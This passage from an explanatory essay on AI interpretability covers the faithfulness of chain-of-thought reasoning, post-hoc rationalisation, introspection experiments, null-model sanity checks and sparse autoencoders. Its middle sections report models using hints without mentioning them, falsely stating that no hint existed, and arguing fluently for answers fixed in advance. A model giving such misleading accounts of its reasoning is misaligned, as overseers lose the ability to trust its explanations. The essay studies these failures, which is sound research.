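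But the model's explanation is a rationalisation only if the internal analysis is right. That analysis relies on a substitute network that imperfectly imitates the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses to test by intervening on the original. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

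The researchers did test the last-digit route, using a citation whose year of publication the model had to predict. The journal's volume number was 36, and adding that to 1959 gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit. It doesn't count against the school method, though, because that method also begins by adding the last digits, and 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does.

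The two accounts differ on how the model gets the tens digit. The citation experiment cannot rule out a carrying step that the analysis missed. A more decisive experiment would replace the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 3 while the model adds 36 and 59. The school method would then give 84, because there would be nothing to carry, whereas a model that combined "near 92" with "ends in 4" would give 94. The model's explanation is partly right on either account, since both involve combining the 6 and the 9.

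### Influences that written reasoning leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation came after its answer, so it could not have helped to produce it. Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text feeds into the computation of the answer, so it can affect it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and whether it mentions everything else that affects the answer.

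In one kind of experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the hint is there, the hint caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the text they added significantly shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it.

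In 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The models usually did not mention the hints they had demonstrably used, and some even wrote that they saw no hints in the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that the models in Chen's study mentioned the hints they used 25–39% of the time, while *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a figure of less than 20% for the same study.

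Leaving out a cause is different from misstating it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the considerations it does mention may all have influenced the answer along with the hint. Craver's standard allows an explanation to omit details that make no difference to the question being asked. But if the question is why the model answered B when it would otherwise have answered C, the hint does make the difference, and an explanation that omits it fails to answer the question even if everything it mentions is accurate. A model that writes that there was no hint makes a false statement about its prompt.

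Hint experiments also involve unusual prompts. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for rationalisation in response to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, the second reversing the first, so answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction. They asked fifteen leading models from six developers each question ten times.

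When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those wrong answers, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either argument looks acceptable by itself, but the model applied a different standard to each question.

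Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a larger reasoning budget, because it sometimes answered questions it had previously declined to answer and invented grounds for those answers.

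These patterns suggest that a model leans towards an answer first and then argues for it, but Arcuschin and colleagues say they have not established the direction of causality. Rewording a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which then produce the different answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other. They also found that probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began. The low rates do not show that the remaining reasoning is faithful, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still describe the wrong process.

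### Is the answer settled before the reasoning starts?

Language models can choose a word well before they write it. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, they found that features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before the model began that line. Suppressing those features changed how the line ended.

A model might settle on an answer first and then produce an argument for it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues called this post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested for it by cutting off the reasoning partway through and asking for an answer. If the model gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the rest.

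Cox and colleagues looked for the answer in the model's activations. They asked five small chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded the activations just before each model began to reason. They took the difference between the average activations for cases that ended in yes and those that ended in no, and used this direction as a probe on new questions. On most tasks the probe scored above 0.9, where chance would give 0.5. This means that, given one case of each kind, the probe ranked the yes case higher more than 90% of the time.

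To test whether this direction affected the answers, they steered along it while the models reasoned and answered. This flipped more answers than adding an equally long vector in an unrelated direction. The unrelated vectors also flipped some answers, up to about half, the rate expected if the disruption made a model guess at random.

The steered models often wrote reasoning to match the new answer. One justified a sentence about Lionel Messi by claiming he is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. But Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector at every token, including the final answer, so they may have pushed the answer directly without changing any earlier decision. They acknowledge this possibility. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

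Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the decision to call an external tool, such as a search engine or calculator. A probe predicted this decision with a score above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning. Steering at the highest strengths flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the steering direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

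In one example, the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs. With steering, it noted the same problem but reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Since the researchers had imposed the decision to use the tool, the argument for it was a rationalisation. The experiment shows that models can rationalise fluently, but not how often they do so without steering. Here too the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the changes in its choice do not isolate the effect of a decision made before it began writing.

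Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, returned to cutting off the text. They gave three reasoning models problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only the attempts in which the reasoning improved the result. After each sentence $i$ they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. The sentence with the largest increase,

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1},$$

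marks what they call the commitment boundary. In one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, so the answer usually emerged in a single step. This happened 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task. A model from Google's Gemma family often reached its answer after only 13–23%.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. They call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it, even where the model writes that it is rechecking its work.

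That may be too strong. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can still have an effect. A recheck that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, whether the check was genuine or only for show. Telling the two apart would require planting a mistake and seeing whether the model corrects it.

### Reasoning that the task requires

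The results from before the boundary give more support to the written reasoning. In many attempts, the model was confident in one answer and then switched to another. Changing the numbers in this part of the text often changed its final answer. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, it is harder for it to write steps unrelated to the solution.

Cox and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, and their probes also did worst on this task, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. But the 0.88 was for Gemma 2 9B, the model that gained the most. On questions about anachronisms, another model gained 12 percentage points from reasoning even though a probe could predict its final answers almost perfectly beforehand.

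Training may also affect whether a model reaches its decision before it reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about whether to intervene. Probes could barely detect its decision until near the end of the reasoning. In a version that answered directly, they detected the decision almost perfectly from the start (a score of 0.997). This suggests that the reasoning model reached its decision as it wrote, although probe evidence is correlational.

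A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that the extra text might help only by giving the model more computation, or might carry information in a code that human readers miss. They also note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer early for certain reasons and then write those reasons down accurately.

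Little of this protection applies to refusals. A model can usually recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without working through any steps, so the reasons it gives could be wrong without affecting the refusal.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

All these experiments compare what a model writes with what caused its answer. Even if the two match, Nisbett and Wilson's objection remains, because the model might have guessed correctly from general knowledge. To show that a model has access to its own internal state, researchers need to test it on a state it could not guess.

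Researchers at Anthropic created such states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They told a model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then steered it with a vector for a particular concept on some trials and injected nothing on control trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar design. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that half of the trials are controls and ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

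The Anthropic researchers found that models can sometimes identify the injection trials and name the concept. In one example, they injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. It did this before it had written anything in capitals, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. An outsider could not have guessed the concept from the prompt either.

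A model naming an injected concept is weak evidence on its own, because steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept whatever the question. It is better evidence if the model reports an injection when there is one and not otherwise. Researchers also have to rule out that the injection just makes the model more likely to say yes, for example by asking it unrelated yes-or-no questions during the same injection.

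If a model passes these tests, this is evidence that its report depended on its internal state on those trials, but some details of the report may still be inaccurate. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, described the injected thought as overly intense and said that it stood out unnaturally, and the Anthropic researchers caution that these details may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question. A model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer in ordinary use, because that requires identifying which of its many internal states led to the answer.

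Researchers could try a version of this test on refusals by steering a model into refusing a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and then asking it why it refused. A model that relied on a theory of why models refuse would probably cite a danger that the recipe doesn't pose. A model with some access to the cause might report that it had found nothing wrong with the request and had refused anyway.

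## Would the same method explain a network that has learned nothing?

Researchers can rationalise too. When they report that a layer represents sentiment or that a neuron detects song titles, they have usually collected activations, run an analysis and described the strongest results. If the same procedure would have given an equally convincing description of a network with no such mechanism, the description is poor evidence about the original network. Researchers can check for this by repeating the procedure on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism, such as one with random weights.

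### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon came from a fish market and went into the scanner an hour later. A standard analysis still found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the task.

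A scan of this kind divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 130,000 of them, and the analysis tests each one separately for a signal that follows the task. If researchers accept any result that noise would produce no more than once in a thousand tests, noise alone will give them about 130 "active" voxels. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a voxel counts only if noise would produce its result no more than once in 130 million tests. Bennett said he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who still reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them.

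*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, borrows the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its main demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. The experimenters fed this network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether each direction in each layer correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations.

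They also trained a probe on the same random network, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove this result, because it isn't a fluke. A random network turns the word "dreadful" into meaningless numbers, but it does so in much the same way each time, and a probe can learn that those numbers tend to go with bad reviews. The activations carry information about sentiment because the words do, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment.

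### Saliency maps and the outline of a bird

Computer-vision researchers had already encountered this problem with saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until nothing learned remained. Maps that show what the classifier has learned should change as its weights are replaced. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score, did change. But maps from a popular variant, guided backpropagation, stayed the same and still outlined a bird after the classifier could no longer recognise one.

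The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A bird's outline seems a sensible reason for answering "bird", so people looking at the map had no cause for suspicion. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image, which leaves the bird visible whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from these methods still looked right after randomisation, although the rank correlation between the old and new pixel values, with signs included, had fallen to zero almost at once.

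Guided backpropagation may have failed the earlier comparison because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. This time guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for the random one. If an image contains only a bird, a map that outlines the bird could reflect either the image or what the network learned, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

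### What a probe can learn from the words

Probes raise a similar difficulty. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that seems to find grammar in a model's activations may only have learned that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They then calculated

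$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real tags} - \text{accuracy on the random tags}.$$

A probe that succeeds by memorising words will do well on both tasks and so have low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a linear probe, selectivity was 26.0 points on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. A probe on a random baseline matched the second layer's accuracy on the real tags but was far less selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe can only do well there by using something that ELMo had learned. Comparing only the accuracies would have suggested that this layer contained nothing about grammar beyond what a random network preserves.

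*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A prompting method scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although it had been the most selective method in another test. Each random tag depends on the word, and a model's activations usually identify the word, so high accuracy on the control task can reflect the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

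*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained networks with random ones more directly. The experimenters train a probe on the real network and on $B$ random versions of it, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty random versions are enough to reach 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In a test with 100 random versions of BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. This means only that much of the other layers' information about parts of speech was already in the words, not that those layers lack it.

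The third experiment used place names and Pythia-160M, a small language model. The experimenters randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it first converts its tokens. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After the embeddings had passed through all the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the apparent map of the world was already in the embeddings.

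### An illustration: 85% against 75%

Suppose a probe for sentiment scores 85% on a trained network, similar probes on 100 random networks average 75%, and guessing would give 50%. The gap between 85% and 75% means little until we know how much the random networks' scores vary. If they all fall between 73% and 77%, none reaches 85% and $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If they vary so widely that twelve reach 85%, $p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the trained network could easily be an ordinary member of the group.

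If the gap is reliable, it shows that training made sentiment easier for this kind of probe to detect, but not that learning accounts for only ten of the 85 points. For every 100 reviews, the probe on a typical random network gets 25 wrong. The probe on the trained network might get between 10 and 25 of those right, while making up to 15 new mistakes on the other reviews. The trained network may represent sentiment quite differently from the random one, as the second layer of ELMo seems to represent grammar differently from its random baseline.

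The gap also doesn't show where the learning happened. Suppose we randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings, and the score rises from 75% to 84%. Then training the layers adds only one point to what the embeddings provide, and it would be misleading to say that a deep layer "computes" sentiment. None of this shows that the network uses the information, either.

A refusal probe trained on a random network would probably score well too, since requests about bombs contain different words from requests about cakes. Even if the probe scores higher on a trained network, that network may only have learned to recognise dangerous topics. One way to rule that out is to test the probe on prompts that all mention explosives but only some of which the model refuses.

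### Labels for neurons and features

People often label a neuron by reading the text that activates it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for a trained BERT, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. The sentences from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

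Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or for their high activations. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations. They agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not finding patterns in just any set. The neurons studied had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

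Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the way BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and places each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another and to have something in common. A label such as "questions about songs" correctly describes those sentences but not what the neuron does in general. This comparison has a narrower purpose than one with a random network. BERT had learned a great deal, and the researchers found some directions that seemed to track a concept more widely. The random directions cast doubt on the idea that a neuron must be a meaningful unit because its top sentences share a theme.

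A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find better units than neurons. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are directions from a large learned list and all but a few of the amounts $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Each direction is a proposed feature. The list can have tens of thousands of entries, so researchers get a language model to write a label for each feature and then test the label. In one such test, a language model reads the label and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

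Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They tested the labels of 100 features from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest model the random versions scored noticeably worse. The test could produce low scores, since the labels did little better than chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

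Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose the embeddings are already sums of a few features, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. An SAE could find them although the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also involve steps that are not simple multiplications, but in the toy networks that Heap and colleagues tried, these seemed to preserve such structure or even add to it.

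The features did differ. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. A label like "the word *the*" can be accurate and score highly in either kind of network. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something extra in a trained model, not that there is nothing extra for them to find.

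Randomising the SAE instead of the model gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of each SAE random. In some they fixed the features' directions at random or let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and in others they fixed the pattern of inputs that activates each feature. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretable labels, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's output. The rest of each restricted SAE could still learn, so these were not completely random explanations, but the scores give little reason to think that the ordinary SAEs had found the model's own features.

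### Testing circuits against random circuits

A circuit needs a different null model, because a network with random weights can't do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared six published circuits with random circuits from the same model. Two were in small networks built to run a known program, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. One of these four, in the language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

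Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests:

- The circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a given example as the other way round.
- Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers had added to it.

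Both engineered circuits passed all three tests, but none of the discovered circuits passed the first. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the other two, and a circuit that completes the documentation of computer code passed only the last. The circuit for years and one that finds the indirect object of a sentence failed all three. Removing about half of the connections in the circuit for years did not make it less faithful.

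The circuits discovered for years and for indirect objects reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They include parts they don't need and leave out others that matter, but an arbitrary set of components would not have supported the same explanations.

Passing either of the first two strict tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the data fail to reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The comparison with random circuits also depends on the size of those circuits and how the researchers sample them.

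### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures like these into four kinds:

- *Estimation error* means that the result would change with another sample of data, another random starting point or a proper statistical correction. The correlations in the random BERT are an example.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly. The networks that add on a circle would defeat a researcher who insisted on finding a single straight line from small numbers to large ones.
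- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A *mismatch between the estimand and the claim* means that researchers measured one quantity and drew a conclusion about another. Someone who trains a probe on the random BERT and announces that the network computes sentiment has made this mistake.

Larger samples and standard statistics help with estimation error, and null models expose many of the mismatches. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a small network. The input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A researcher who sets B to zero finds that A alone reproduces every output, and may conclude that A is the circuit. Another researcher could set A to zero and conclude the same about B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are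 the same size.

Comparing this network with random ones wouldn't help either. Most random networks would fail to copy the input to the output, so the account that names only A and the account that names only B would both pass the test easily. This is one reason the paper calls ruling out dead salmons "a low bar". A further experiment separates the accounts. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which would be impossible if B were the whole circuit. Doing the same to B rules out the account that names only A, leaving only the account that includes both components.

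Richer experiments of this kind can still mislead. Researchers have used them to map algorithms onto networks with random weights. In the tiny network, the experimenters also knew in advance which interventions would distinguish between the accounts. A large model may have backup components that take over only in certain contexts, and nobody yet has a general way to find the experiment that would reveal them.

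## Are the parts named in an explanation the model's own parts?

In the small network with two copies of its input, everyone could agree that A and B were the parts and disagree only about which mattered. With a language model, researchers have to decide what the parts are before they can ask what each one does. Someone who claims that a "harmful request" feature triggers refusals has already divided the model's activations into features, and a different division might not include that feature.

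### From neurons to directions

Neurons are the obvious candidates for parts, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

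Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about cats, law or football. It could use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cats} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{law} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{football} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If a text is about only one of these topics, the pair of numbers shows which. But the first number changes for all three topics, so it has no single meaning. The scheme also fails when a text combines topics. A text equally about law and football gives (−1, 0), which could be misread as a negative value for cats.

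According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, concepts correspond to directions like these rather than to neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's representation of a text $x$, $a_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is how much of that concept the text contains. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the amounts for tennis, both players and England would be above zero, and nearly all the others would be zero. This sparsity makes it possible in principle to work out the amounts even when there are far more concepts than dimensions.

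The hypothesis may not suit every concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces. The networks that add by placing numbers on a circle are a simple case. A few features that together span the circle's plane can describe it, and so can many features that each cover a short arc. Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who looked only at a feature for "numbers from 40 to 50" would not guess that there was a circle.

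### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and the amounts from activations alone. Its encoder computes the amounts $z_j \geq 0$, and its decoder combines them with the learned directions $d_j$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$. (Real SAEs also add a constant.) Training adjusts both halves to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

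over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every unit of activity at a rate $\lambda$. Researchers hold the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller amounts. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest amounts for each input.

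Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to show how this objective can produce the wrong parts. Suppose a network represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a blue square gives the activation (1, 1), and set $\lambda$ to 0.1:

| Features used | Amounts | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
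| Blue | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Blue and square | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Blue square", direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The combined feature has the lowest total, although the network represents colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each property. A larger SAE could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and would then need only one active feature per picture. Those nine features would reconstruct every picture perfectly and have accurate labels, but none would match any of the six properties the network represents.

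### Different runs, different lists

If SAEs find a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in another and counted the pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

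Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A researcher who had trained only that SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the citation feature existed.

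Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a given SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. The smaller number of features may partly explain the better agreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of features grows.

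Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the labels could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. Agreement between runs can therefore reveal a problem that tests of labels miss, although a feature could appear in every run without the model using it.

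The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because each SAE divided the plane into a different set of directions. In such cases the plane is a better candidate for a part of the model than any single direction in it.

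### Splitting, absorption and what is left over

The number of features in the list matters, as well as the starting point. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from each SAE to the next smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some additions did improve it, which means the smaller list had been incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had no similar feature.

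Other features in the larger SAEs only divided up differently what the smaller SAEs had already captured. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace a broad one. Earlier researchers had found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. An SAE may have one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Since "lion" always begins with L, the "lion" feature can include that information in its own direction, and the general feature then does not activate on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this with first-letter features in a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found more absorption in SAEs that were wider (had more features) or sparser. A label such as "begins with L" can therefore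 be right for most words but fail on a few without an obvious reason. Similarly, someone monitoring a "harmful request" feature could miss requests about nerve gas if a nerve gas feature had absorbed the general one.

Larger SAEs also combine features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in an SAE with 49,152 features, to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features that included science, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. Given the components of one feature, a language model identified which of five features they came from 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The model the first SAE was trained on may also represent Einstein as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those of related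 concepts.

No SAE's features fully account for the model's activations. The largest of the eight SAEs had 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its reconstruction error was still 42% as large. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, so much of what SAEs miss is systematic. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. An explanation made only of SAE features may therefore omit something the model relies on, and adding more features may not fix this.

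### Why accurate reconstruction does not settle the features

The blue square already has two perfect reconstructions, and mathematicians who study sparse sums have worked out when this can happen. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a classical condition that uses the *spark* of a list $D$, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels out. If

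$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m,$$

then no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most $m$ features. The list "blue, square, blue square" has a spark of 3, because the third direction is a combination of the first two. Descriptions with one feature are unique, since 3 is greater than 2. With two features allowed, the spark would have to be greater than 4, and the activation (1, 1) does have two descriptions. Computing the spark of a real SAE's list is not feasible, so researchers use weaker substitutes for this condition.

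The condition also takes the list as given, whereas an SAE has to learn its list and encoder together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that even a fixed list may not determine which features are active. They constructed a list for which any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different features on some inputs.

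They then compared four SAE designs on Pythia-160M. The design with the lowest error (0.148) was also the least consistent between runs. Of the features active in either of two runs on the same input, 37.5% were active in both. Another design had a higher error (0.177), but its overlap was 63.1%.

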